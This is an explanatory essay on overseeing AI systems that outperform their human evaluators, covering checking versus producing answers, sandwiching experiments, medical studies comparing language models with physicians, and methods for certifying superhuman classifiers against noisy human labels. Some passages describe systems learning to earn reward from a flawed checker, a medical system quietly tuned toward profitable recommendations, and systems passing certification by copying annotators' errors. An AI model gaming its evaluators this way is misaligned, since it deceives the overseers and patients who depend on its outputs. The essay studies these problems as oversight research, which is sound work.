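# Oversight of AI systems that outperform their human evaluators

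## What oversight requires when the overseer is less capable

Overseeing an AI system means testing it, correcting it and choosing what it learns from. The overseer can be a person, a committee or another AI system. Oversight is simple while the overseer knows the task better than the system, but it gets harder once the system is more accurate, as is now the case in some medical tasks.

A physician who reads X-rays for fractures is right in 80% of cases, and hospital rules require her to approve the output of an AI system that is right in 90%. If she approves everything, her review doesn't improve on the system's 90%. Accuracy falls to 80% if she substitutes her own reading whenever she disagrees. To do better than 90%, she has to object mostly when the system is wrong, and she has to identify those cases using judgment that is less accurate than the system's.

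An overseer has three jobs. It has to measure how good the system is (and so establish that the 90% figure is true), catch errors in individual cases, and supply the labels, ratings or corrections from which the system learns. Being less capable than the system limits the overseer differently in each job.

### What each job loses

An overseer who is less capable than the system lacks a reliable set of correct answers to measure it against. If the hospital scores the system against the physician's own readings, which are right 80% of the time, a flawless system would score 80% because it would disagree with her every time she was wrong. The score doesn't separate her mistakes from the system's, so disagreement is no longer good evidence of a fault in the system. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) raises the practical question of what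 a human overseer should do when a system trained under this kind of supervision appears to be misbehaving. Partial knowledge still helps. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) estimates a system's accuracy using judgments from specialists who cannot answer a question that spans several fields but can say that one of the options is definitely wrong.

An overseer who tries to catch errors will also raise false alarms. If the physician's errors and the system's are independent, she will object to 260 of every 1,000 yes-or-no readings and be right about 80 of them. That calculation assumes she judges each film on its merits, but people who believe a machine is good often accept its output without enough checking, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that a language model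 was usually but not always right, and let them research its answers online. The participants became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Errors are also harder to catch in long outputs. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people reviewing a step-by-step record of a computer-using agent missed small errors that had large effects.

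A weak overseer does the most damage when her judgments are used as the training signal, because training reinforces the errors she misses. A checker that wrongly accepts one bad answer in twenty is still useful for spot checks, but a system that gets thousands of attempts at passing it can learn to produce the kind of bad answer it accepts. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) therefore sets three requirements for a checker used in training: its verdicts track the truth, checking an answer takes far fewer resources than producing one, and a system trained against it cannot systematically earn reward for false claims. Proof-checking software, program execution and the rules of games meet these requirements. Human raters and AI judges (models that grade other models) fail the last one under enough optimization pressure.

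*Proof-Carrying Cognition* simulates a program that draws many candidate answers and keeps the one its checker scores highest. If the checker's scores have correlation ρ with true quality, the expected gain is ρ times the gain from a perfect checker. At ρ = 0.5, half the gain is lost, however many candidates the program draws. The loss can be greater in training. Gao and colleagues (2023), whom the paper cites, optimised against a fixed learned reward. That reward kept rising, while the "gold" reward, their stand-in for true quality, peaked and then fell. The paper concludes that a model cannot improve beyond its judge's ability to tell good answers from bad. Research on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels, tests this limit directly.

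### Better at what, and how often

The 90% figure applies to only one task. A system that beats physicians at finding wrist fractures may be useless at deciding which of them need surgery. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) uses "narrowly superhuman" for a model that outperforms some group of people at a particular task. The choice of group matters as much as the choice of task. In the paper's example, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, might have cleared the low bar of giving better health advice than strangers on Reddit.

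The 90% is also an average, so it can hide a difference between how well the reader does on patients with a fracture and on patients without one. The reference standard is the answer used to judge whether a reading is right, such as the result of a later CT scan. Accuracy is the share of all readings that match it. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a fracture whose fracture the reader finds, and specificity is the share of patients without one whom the reader clears. The table gives invented figures for 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have a fracture according to the reference standard.

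| Reader | Fractures found (of 200) | Healthy patients cleared (of 800) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 140 | 760 | 70% | 95% | 90% |
| Physician | 180 | 620 | 90% | 77.5% | 80% |
| "No fracture" every time | 0 | 800 | 0% | 100% | 80% |

The system is ten percentage points more accurate than the physician but misses three times as many fractures, 60 against 20. The method in the bottom row matches the physician's accuracy without anyone looking at a film. The accuracy ranking also depends on the share of patients who have fractures. In a clinic where half do, the system would score 82.5% and the physician 83.75%, with the same sensitivity and specificity as before. A claim that the AI is more accurate must therefore specify the task, patient population and reference standard before it can support any decision about who should overrule whom.

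An accurate system also may not serve the user's aims. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, call a model capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as a few worked examples or some further training, makes it perform well. They call it misaligned if it is capable of the task but performs poorly when simply asked to do it. GPT-3, for example, had learned from a great deal of medical text, but it was trained to continue a prompt the way a random internet user might. Misalignment in a medical system could be harder to notice. If the developer had tuned the system to recommend the most profitable follow-up, it could still read every X-ray correctly, and no test of fracture detection would expose the problem.

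### Checking and producing

The main reason to think a weaker overseer can cope is that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces the idea to psychology, where people recognise things they could not recall, and to computer science, where the P versus NP problem is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* compares tasks by how hard they are to check relative to doing them. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a second, but finding out whether it benefits a population takes years.

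A mathematical proof is relatively easy to check, because a reader who would never have found the argument can still test whether each line follows from earlier ones. A chess player can similarly check a move that forces checkmate by trying every reply and finding that each one loses. This check doesn't work for a quiet move whose benefit appears thirty moves later. Cotra suggests that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good. Training it was still straightforward because the rules of Go determine who won, so a system can have an excellent training signal even when no human can competently check its individual moves.

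A fracture that the system has marked on the film is also easy to check, since the physician looks at one spot instead of searching the whole image. When the system reports no fracture, she has to read the whole film herself to check. She can therefore catch the system's 40 false alarms in the table with little effort, but not the 60 fractures it missed.

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when small checks add up to a reason for accepting a claim. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however cleverly the system answers. One of their examples is Freivalds' test for matrix multiplication. To check a claim that A times B equals C, the reader picks a random vector r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes much less arithmetic than redoing the multiplication. A wrong C fails each round at least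 half the time, so the chance that it passes five rounds is at most 1/32, or about 3%. But the reader can also make mistakes. If she carries out each round correctly 98% of the time, a correct C passes all five about 90% of the time, and every further round lowers that figure.

The method depends on faults being visible wherever the reader looks. Zhang and colleagues also discuss a conference schedule, where the organiser checks one requirement at random. If the schedule breaks one of its 20 requirements, the organiser has a 5% chance of finding the fault.

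A long treatment plan resembles that schedule, but there are no fixed records to check it against. It combines drugs, doses and responses to test results that do not exist yet, and the patient follows only one plan, so nobody sees how the alternative would have gone. A single prognosis is even harder to check. If the system gives a patient a 70% chance of surviving five years, either outcome will be compatible with the forecast. Checking several hundred such forecasts together would show whether the system's percentages are sound, but this is slow and does not identify individual errors. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), on university mathematics, makes a similar point about tasks with no easy check, which is that judging the work takes nearly all the competence needed to do it, and often more, since a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid.

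Experiments on language models support the idea that checking is easier than producing in only some settings. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult open-ended mathematics, three models graded the steps of their own solutions, and each agreed with human annotators on a larger share of steps than it had got right. This is a lower bar than it sounds, because a model that approved every step would agree with the annotators exactly as often as its steps were correct. On factual questions, checking may have no advantage. *The Future of Facts* cites a test by Song and colleagues that found no gap between producing and checking on one standard set.

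A checker can sometimes make up for being weaker by making different mistakes from the system it checks. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports that on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, a model of equal size from another family detected errors as well as a much stronger model did. On TriviaQA, which has open-ended answers, stronger checkers did better. This is mildly good news for the physician, because her usefulness depends partly on whether she misreads the same films as the system.

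### Scalable oversight and the sandwich

Researchers call these problems scalable oversight. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) introduced the term for a narrower difficulty, which is that good evaluation takes too long to do often. Its example is an office-cleaning robot that should throw away stray candy wrappers but set aside stray cellphones. A user who spent hours inspecting the office could say exactly how well the robot had done, but nobody has hours for every training example, so the robot learns from quicker substitutes, such as whether any dirt is visible. Bowman and colleagues shifted the meaning to supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the relevant skills, and the *Scalable Oversight* reference entry on the online forum LessWrong now describes it as reliable supervision of AI outputs even as AIs become smarter than humans. Hiring more physicians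 as evaluators solves the 2016 problem, but not the later one if each of them is right 80% of the time.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) treats the problem of overseeing a more capable system as one of degree. It gives the overseer and the system ratings like those of chess players, then uses the ratings to estimate the probability that oversight succeeds. Proposed remedies include debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge.

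If nobody can check a system's work, nobody can tell whether a remedy has improved oversight. Cotra proposed testing remedies on tasks where some experts still outperform the model. She called this sandwiching because the model's knowledge falls between that of the experts and that of a less capable group, who try to get expert-quality work out of it. For example, people who cannot program might supervise a coding model. Bowman and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure. The non-experts work with the model, without help from the experts, until they are convinced that it performs well, and the experts then grade the result. Researchers repeat the cycle with new techniques, hoping to find one that succeeds on the first attempt, because a real overseer of a superior system would have no experts to grade the result.

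In their own, simpler trial, participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. On MMLU, participants averaged 57% alone, the model reached 66% with its best prompting, and participants using the model reached 75%. On reading questions about a long story, with five minutes per question, the figures were 49%, 67% and 77%. These are large gains from conversation alone, but they come from four people per task, after the researchers dropped one unusually strong participant from each group, and participants saw the correct answer after every question. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since the group's pooled vote was right 81% of the time on the MMLU questions where it was most certain.

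Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the MMLU data and found that participants who went beyond one turn of conversation were less likely to answer correctly. They suspect that part of the gain came from people following a simple rule of answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. The rule works as long as people have knowledge that the model lacks, and they have less of it as models improve. In their own two studies, simple protocols of this kind brought no overall improvement, although showing people arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong. These results are more relevant to the physician, whose system already has most of her knowledge about fractures.

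More recently, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) used a looser version of the sandwiching format in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*. Non-experts specified websites by choosing among options, one small decision at a time, and could answer "don't know". Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote a specification that met 55% of the intended requirements, compared with 36% after ordinary conversation, which is the paper's headline gain of 54%. The same model met 46% with no conversation at all, so the gain over that baseline is about a fifth. A language model simulated most of the non-experts and another model did most of the grading, so models largely replaced people in two layers of the sandwich.

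None of this appears to have reached routine use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known documented case of a leading AI laboratory applying such a protocol in production. Sandwiching also cannot be used where it is most needed, because it requires someone more capable than the model to grade the result. A hospital whose best radiologists are less accurate than its software would have to grade the software against something else, such as a later CT scan or the patient's outcome.

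## Medical studies in which AI outperformed physicians

Since 2024, several research groups have given physicians and language models the same clinical cases and scored both sets of answers. The models usually scored higher, sometimes by a wide margin.

Goh and colleagues ran two randomised trials of OpenAI's GPT-4. The first (2024) tested diagnosis, and the second (2025) tested management, or what to do next for the patient. Four more comparisons came from Google's work on AMIE, a conversational medical system. McDuff and colleagues (2025) used published cases, Tu and colleagues (2025) and Saab and colleagues (2026) used consultations with actors playing patients, and Liévin and colleagues (2026) tested treatment decisions over several visits. Brodeur and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o1 on tasks that included real emergency cases, and Ferber and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI models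 on hospital records. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published results in *Science* for the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO).

The table gives the main results. Microsoft's scores come from IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. The other figures come from the supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*. NEJM stands for the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

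| Study | Task and cases | Physicians | Model | Physicians alone | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh 2024 | Diagnostic reasoning, 6 written cases | 50 in internal, emergency or primary care | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh 2025 | Management reasoning, 5 written cases | 92 in the same fields | GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff 2025 | Right diagnosis among ten guesses, 302 NEJM cases | 20 in internal medicine | PaLM 2, fine-tuned | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
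| Tu 2025 | Right first diagnosis, 159 acted scenarios | 20 in primary care | PaLM 2, fine-tuned | 66% | – | 78% |
| Saab 2026 | Right diagnosis among three, acted consultations with images | 19 in primary care | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68% | – | 80% |
| Liévin 2026 | Appropriate plan at first visit, 100 acted scenarios | 21 in primary care | Gemini 1.5 Flash, fine-tuned | 72% | – | 95% |
| Brodeur 2026 | Diagnosis on arrival, 76 emergency cases | More than 100 across six experiments | o1 | 55.3% | – | 67.1% |
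| Ferber 2026 | Diagnosis from emergency records, 311 cases | 10 in internal medicine, radiology or haemato-oncology | GPT-4o and o1-preview | 78.1% | – | 87.8% |
| MAI-DxO 2026 | Diagnosis in stages, 304 NEJM cases | Generalists | GPT-5 | 36.1% | – | 83.2% |
| MAI-DxO 2026 | Diagnosis in stages, 325 emergency cases | Generalists | GPT-5 | 46.8% | – | 80.3% |

The percentages measure different things. In the Goh trials, they are scores for reasoning, so GPT-4's 92% doesn't mean it diagnosed 92% of patients correctly. McDuff and colleagues counted a case as solved if the right diagnosis appeared anywhere in a list of ten, which is a much easier standard than ranking it first.

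Three of the studies also tested physicians who could use the model. In the 2024 Goh trial, GPT-4 alone scored 18 points higher than physicians without it, but physicians with access to it scored only two points higher. Access closed about half of the gap in the McDuff study and nearly all of a smaller gap in the 2025 Goh trial. Access to a better system therefore doesn't guarantee that its user will perform as well as the system does.

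Brodeur and colleagues, at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, came closer to ordinary practice than most studies did. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), they included patients whom the hospital's emergency department had already treated, and graded the diagnoses at three points between triage and admission. The triage scores in the table correspond to 51 of 76 cases for o1 and 42 for the physicians. The nine-case gap is small enough that a repeat of the study could plausibly narrow or close it. o1's lead was much larger on other tasks in the same study, at 97% against 74% for diagnostic reasoning and 89% against 34% for management.

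### How the MAI-DxO test worked

Most earlier tests gave the model a complete case summary, whereas a physician starts with much less and has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce that process in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. The paper was the preprint version of the Microsoft study, and it used an earlier model and stricter rules for the physicians than the *Science* paper did.

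"Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models" tests physicians and AI systems on 304 consecutive cases that the New England Journal of Medicine published between 2017 and 2025 as clinicopathological conferences, a series of difficult teaching cases. Each case opens with two or three sentences about the patient. One describes a 52-year-old man in Argentina with a fever, failing lungs, cloudy patches on his scans and an unusually high share of red cells in his blood. The physician or AI system can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis.

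A separate language model, called the gatekeeper, holds the full case file and releases only what the player requests. Requests must be specific, such as a complete blood count rather than "blood work". The gatekeeper reports findings but does not interpret them. If the player orders a test that the original doctors never ran, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result without saying so. In early trials it replied "Not Available" instead, from which players could infer that they were pursuing the wrong diagnosis. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies flagged eight as possibly problematic and found none that gave away the diagnosis. However, the model that invents the results has the diagnosis in its case file, and real results might have been less consistent with that diagnosis.

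For this task, MAI-DxO has an existing language model play five doctors in turn. One keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, another picks tests that would distinguish between them, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to poor-value tests, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. The panel considered toxins available in the hospital, asked about sanitiser and confirmed the answer with a targeted test, at a total cost of $795. Without the panel, the same model settled on antibiotic poisoning, ordered tests including a brain scan, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431.

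The human participants were 21 physicians from the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They worked on the 56 most recent cases, using the same text interface as the AI. Nori and colleagues barred them from search engines, language models and other online medical sources because the cases and their answers are published online. The researchers set no time limit but asked the physicians to finish as many cases as they could. The physicians spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case.

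OpenAI's o3 language model scored each diagnosis by comparing it with the published one on a five-point scale written by physicians. A five meant the diagnosis was identical or more specific. A four meant it named the right disease but missed a minor detail, so treatment would stay largely the same. A three meant it was in the right general category but contained an error serious enough to change the next tests or the outlook. Fours and fives counted as correct. Because o3 also powered the main version of MAI-DxO, the researchers had in-house physicians regrade 112 diagnoses, half from the AI and half from humans. The physicians' grades differed from o3's in five cases, and in four of those the physicians considered o3 too strict. Generous grading is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

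The researchers also estimated the cost of each diagnosis. They counted each visit, which could include several questions, as $300 and priced tests using American billing codes and one large health system's 2023 price list. A language model estimated prices for the few tests they could not match. The totals leave out the patient's discomfort, the risks of invasive tests and the wait for results.

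The physicians diagnosed 19.9% of cases correctly at an average cost of $2,963, and the best of them reached 41%. One version of MAI-DxO was both more accurate and less expensive, reaching 79.9% for about $2,400. The most accurate version reached 85.5% but cost $7,184, more than twice what the physicians spent.

The underlying model accounts for most of the lead. With a simple prompt and no panel, o3 reached 78.6%. Adding the panel without a budget raised that to 81.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. The panel did cut the cost of testing by about 40%, and it helped weaker models more.

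### Choosing the physicians and the cases

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) objects that the preprint compared AI with generalists on extreme cases and did not let the generalists use search engines or ask colleagues for advice. It also gives less weight to results that a developer reports about its own product, as Microsoft did here.

Physicians in the *Science* paper could consult reference materials, which partly answers the first objection. According to a Czech report, SMARTmania's *AI Microsoftu porazila lékaře, jenže skutečného pacienta ještě neviděla*, physicians solved 36% of the NEJM cases with medical literature and 22% without it. The ban on references had therefore exaggerated MAI-DxO's lead. The system was nearly four times as accurate as physicians without references, but 2.3 times as accurate as those who had them. Physicians with references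 still trailed the system by 47 percentage points, so the ban doesn't fully explain its lead.

The lack of specialists in these studies is harder to dismiss. A family doctor who suspects an unusual cancer refers the patient to an oncologist, so the diagnosis she would reach alone is a poor measure of what patients receive. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that no single doctor could be expected to master the full range of these cases, and ask whether AI should be compared with an individual or a hospital team. None of the studies in the table appears to have matched each case with a specialist in the disease, let alone a team. The studies support the claim that AI can outperform a generalist working alone, which matters most where specialists are scarce.

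The choice of cases also has a large effect on physicians' scores. Ferber and colleagues and the *Science* paper both drew emergency cases from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. Physicians were right 78.1% of the time in the first study, compared with 87.8% for the AI. In the second, physicians scored 46.8% and the AI 80.3%. The AI's lead was about ten points in the first study and more than 33 in the second. Ferber and colleagues' cases covered only eight diagnoses, which probably made them easier, but the two studies also used different physicians and models.

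The NEJM cases also include no healthy patients and none with harmless complaints, so the researchers could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a serious disease in someone who didn't have one. In a family practice, where many patients have minor problems, a system trained or instructed to look for rare diseases could cause many unnecessary biopsies and still score extremely well on this test.

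Text chat favours the AI as well. Language models routinely work in text, but *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* notes that the format was unfamiliar to the physicians in the AMIE studies. Chat also removes information that doctors ordinarily use, such as how a patient walks or whether she hesitates before answering. Saab and colleagues added skin photographs, heart tracings and clinical documents, but neither the AI nor the physicians could examine the patient. Brodeur and colleagues used only text.

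When a test is built from old records, clinicians have already done much of the clinical work, such as examining the patient, noticing a swollen lymph node and deciding it was worth recording. IBTimes UK makes this point about MAI-DxO, whose gatekeeper draws on records that human clinicians compiled. The system may be better at interpreting the findings, but these tests provide little evidence about whether it could have obtained them from a frightened or confused patient.

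The objection that developers were testing their own products applies to the AMIE studies too, but it doesn't explain all the results. Brodeur and colleagues, who worked at a medical school and a hospital, found that a model built by another organisation outperformed physicians.

### Old models and published cases

Medical studies take so long to run and publish that the models they test are often out of date when the results appear. Goh and colleagues tested GPT-4, which dates from March 2023, in both trials. The papers by Brodeur and Ferber came out in 2026 but tested models from 2024. The *Science* version of MAI-DxO used GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Microsoft reported similar results with the newer GPT-5.5. SMARTmania points out that the paper did not cover the latest systems, including GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5.

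Newer models can score much higher than older ones. On Nori and colleagues' test, GPT-4o scored 49.3% with a simple prompt, and o3, which OpenAI released about a year later, scored 78.6% with the same prompt. The older AI scores in the table therefore probably understate what current models could do on the same cases. The results for physicians working with GPT-4 are also weak evidence of how they would work with a newer model.

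A new model may also have learned the answers to an old test in training. Nori and colleagues hid the 56 most recent NEJM cases from the development team until the team had settled on a method. Most of these cases appeared after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the older ones. This is good evidence against memorisation in the models they tested. It is weaker evidence for later models, whose training data may include those 56 cases, so the test needs a steady supply of new cases.

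### A simulation with no clear AI lead

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) did not find that AI alone was significantly better than physicians alone. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In a random selection of consultations, an assistant running on GPT-4o and a smaller model listened and displayed possible diagnoses and suggested questions. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses per consultation. Three other doctors, who didn't know which consultations had included AI help, judged whether any of the submitted diagnoses was correct.

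With the assistant, doctors included the right diagnosis in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it, after adjustment for differences between doctors and cases. The study also compared the unassisted doctors with the assistant's own suggestions, generated in the background. The doctors' odds of being right were 0.56 times the assistant's, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.20 to 1.59. That range includes both a large AI advantage and a modest human one, so the study is poor evidence that the two were equal.

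The design may also have limited the assistant. AMIE and MAI-DxO chose their own questions, but this system worked from conversations that a doctor led. If the doctor never asked about a recent trip, the assistant could not learn of it. Neither side could order laboratory tests or scans. A system that depends on someone else to gather the facts might outperform doctors by less than it would working alone, and hospitals may well use AI this way.

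Cusacovich and colleagues contrast the benefit to doctors with the 2024 Goh trial, where GPT-4 did not significantly improve on conventional resources. But their own comparison group had no external resources, so a search engine or a set of guidelines might have produced some of the 12-point gain. The paper also lists Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant, as an author affiliation.

The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations, and these cases help show whether doctors can catch its errors. Doctors' first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when they could see it and in 19 of 47 (40%) when they could not. The difference might be due to chance, so the study doesn't establish that seeing the suggestion misled anyone. But the 40% shows that doctors and the assistant often make the same mistakes independently.

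AI help appeared to raise accuracy by 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and lower it by eight on the easiest quarter. The method exaggerates this pattern, so it is a less reliable guide to when doctors should see the AI's suggestions. Cusacovich and colleagues classified a case as hard if unassisted doctors had often failed on it. Some cases will have counted as hard because a few doctors had bad luck, and assisted doctors would look better on those cases even if the AI had no effect.

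### Better answers and better care

Language models from several developers have given better answers than generalist physicians on defined reasoning tasks, across several types of test. A patient benefits from a better answer only if someone collects accurate information, acts on the answer and avoids causing harm. A correct diagnosis is no better for the patient than a slightly wrong one if both lead to the same treatment.

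Some tests of these further steps have been less favourable to AI. In Ferber and colleagues' study, the system requested 53.5% of the relevant procedures, well above the physicians' 38.3%, but still missed nearly half. Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 31 language models on NOHARM, a set of 100 real cases that primary care doctors had sent to specialists for advice. Specialists had rated the possible recommendations for benefit and harm. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports that the models' advice could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. It also reports that the models' safety was only moderately related to their scores on other medical tests, so high diagnostic accuracy is weak evidence of safe advice. The supplement has no matching human score, so these figures don't show that physicians would have been safer.

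epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), a summary for clinicians of the Brodeur study, recommends using such models as a source of second opinions until researchers have tested them prospectively, meaning on new patients as they arrive. That is a reasonable reading of the evidence, although the 2024 Goh trial suggests that doctors may not gain much from a good second opinion. Only trials that follow patients can establish whether the final decisions improve their health.

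Microsoft is preparing a study with Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will communicate directly with MAI-DxO. SMARTmania reports that the study could begin within months but has no fixed date. The researchers plan to compare the results with independent assessments by physicians.

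## Measuring accuracy when the answer key comes from less accurate people

Suppose radiologists write the answer key for a test of 1,000 X-rays, labelling each as showing a fracture or not, and 900 of their labels are correct. A flawless system scores only 90% against this key. A system that is 95% accurate, and whose errors are unrelated to the radiologists', matches the key on 855 X-rays where both are right and five where both are wrong, so it scores 86%. A system that reproduces every label, including the wrong ones, scores 100%.

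| System | True accuracy | Score against the key |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 100% | 90% |
| Makes errors unrelated to the key's | 95% | 86% |
| Copies the key's mistakes | 90% | 100% |

The least accurate system gets the highest score. The score of a system that is 95% accurate also depends on which films it gets wrong. It scores 85% if none of its 50 errors fall on films that the radiologists also got wrong, and 95% if all 50 do.

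Researchers could undo the distortion if they knew how accurate the key was and that its errors were independent, but they usually know neither. If the key were 90% accurate and its errors were independent, for example, the score would equal 10% plus 0.8 times the true accuracy, so a score of 86% would imply an accuracy of 95%.

### Certifying superiority without the true answers

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, developed a way to compare a system's accuracy with that of its human annotators when nobody knows the true answers. They call accuracy against the true answers "oracle accuracy", to distinguish it from agreement with human labels. Their method gives an upper bound on the annotators' average oracle accuracy and a lower bound on the system's. If the system's lower bound is higher than the annotators' upper bound, the system is more accurate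 than the average annotator.

The ceiling is calculated from how often the annotators agree with one another. Two radiologists who are both right about a film must agree, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. Xu and colleagues then assume that when one annotator is right, another is at least as likely as usual to be right too, which is plausible because some films are easier than others. The probability that both are right is then at least the product of their accuracies. If one is right 90% of the time and the other 80%, they must agree on at least 72% of films.

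The same inequality holds when an annotator is paired with herself, since she always agrees with herself. Averaging over every ordered pair, including these self-pairs, turns the products of accuracies into the square of the average accuracy. That square can't exceed the average rate of agreement, which gives:

average accuracy ≤ √(average agreement over all pairs)

Suppose any two of three radiologists agree on 80% of films. Of the nine ordered pairs, the three that pair a radiologist with themselves have 100% agreement, and the other six have 80%. The average is 0.867 and its square root is 0.931, so the radiologists' average accuracy is at most 93.1%.

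Leaving out the self-pairs lowers the ceiling to √0.8, or 89.4%. Xu and colleagues use this version in their confidence calculations because the two ceilings converge as the number of annotators grows. It is valid in the example because all three pairs agree equally often, but it can be too low when annotators differ in skill. If one annotator is always right and another is right on half of all yes-or-no cases, they agree half the time. The ceiling without self-pairs is then 70.7%, which is below their average accuracy of 75%.

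The floor on the system's accuracy is its rate of agreement with the annotators' combined label, such as their majority vote. Where the majority is right, a matching answer is also a correct one, so the two rates can differ only because of items where the majority is wrong. The proof assumes that on those items the system gives the true answer at least as often as it repeats the majority's mistake. Its accuracy is therefore at least as high as its agreement. In the table, the 95% accurate system has 860 matches (855 plus 5) and 950 correct answers (855 plus 95).

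A system would have to match the three radiologists' majority vote on more than 93.1% of films to be certified as better than them, or 89.4% under the shortcut. If the radiologists were equally accurate and made independent errors, their 80% agreement would imply an accuracy of 88.7% for each radiologist and 96.5% for their majority vote. A system whose errors were also independent would then need a true accuracy of about 96.4% to reach the higher threshold and 92.4% to reach the lower one. A system with 91% accuracy would be better than the average radiologist but would fail both tests. If the hospital used only one radiologist's labels as its key, even a flawless system would score 88.7% and fail.

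A system with 93% accuracy would also pass the lower threshold despite being less accurate than the radiologists' majority vote, so passing doesn't show that a system outperforms the vote.

These figures assume that researchers know the exact rates of agreement, but in a real test they have only estimates from a sample. Xu and colleagues therefore subtract a margin t₁ from the system's score L and add a margin t₂ to the annotators' average agreement, which is the square of the ceiling U. They choose the margins so that L − t₁ = √(U² + t₂). Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how likely a sample average is to stray far from the true one, puts the chance that a margin t is too small at no more than exp(−2Nt²) for N independent cases. The confidence score is one minus the sum of these bounds for the two margins.

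If a system scored 95% against the 93.1% ceiling, a test of 10,000 films would give about 91% confidence that it was better. With 1,000 films, the formula gives a negative number, so it offers no assurance either way.

### When the system learns the annotators' mistakes

Xu and colleagues checked their assumptions on two tasks with known answers. Ten online workers named the most common colour in 100 computer-generated images and the most common shape in another 100. They were right 83.6% of the time on colour and 54.2% on shape. When one worker was right, another was slightly more likely than usual to be right, as the ceiling requires. On shape images where the workers' combined answer was wrong, a weak image model was right 57.9% of the time and a stronger one 89.5%, as the floor requires.

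These image models had trained on separate generated images, so they could not learn the workers' habits. But if a medical system trains on the readings of radiologists who consistently miss one kind of fracture, it can learn to miss that fracture too. Random errors matter less because they tend to cancel out over many examples. Xu and colleagues cite 1970 work by Goldberg in which a model trained to imitate experts' predictions made better predictions than the experts did. A model trained on human labels can therefore still outperform the people who supplied them, but training on those labels makes the floor unreliable.

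A system can even pass the test while being less accurate than the average annotator. Suppose two of the three radiologists miss the same 100 subtle fractures in 1,000 films and make no other mistakes, while the third, a specialist, makes none. Their average accuracy is 93.3%, and their agreement gives a ceiling of 97.8%. The majority vote is wrong on those 100 films because the specialist is outvoted two to one. A system that copies the majority vote therefore scores 100% and passes, although it is right only 90% of the time.

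The assumption behind the ceiling can fail when evaluators have complementary skills. If one radiologist is best at wrists and another at hips, learning that the first is right makes it more likely that the film shows a wrist, and so less likely that the second is right.

Xu and colleagues applied the test to language models from 2020 and earlier. In the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), annotators rated how positive or negative a piece of text was, and the researchers divided the rating scale into two or five classes. In SNLI, annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither.

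| Task | Ceiling with self-agreement | Ceiling without it | Best listed model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, two classes | 96.0% | 93.9% | 97.1% |
| SST, five classes | 79.0% | 66.0% | 59.1% |
| SNLI, three classes | 90.4% | 87.9% | 91.9% |

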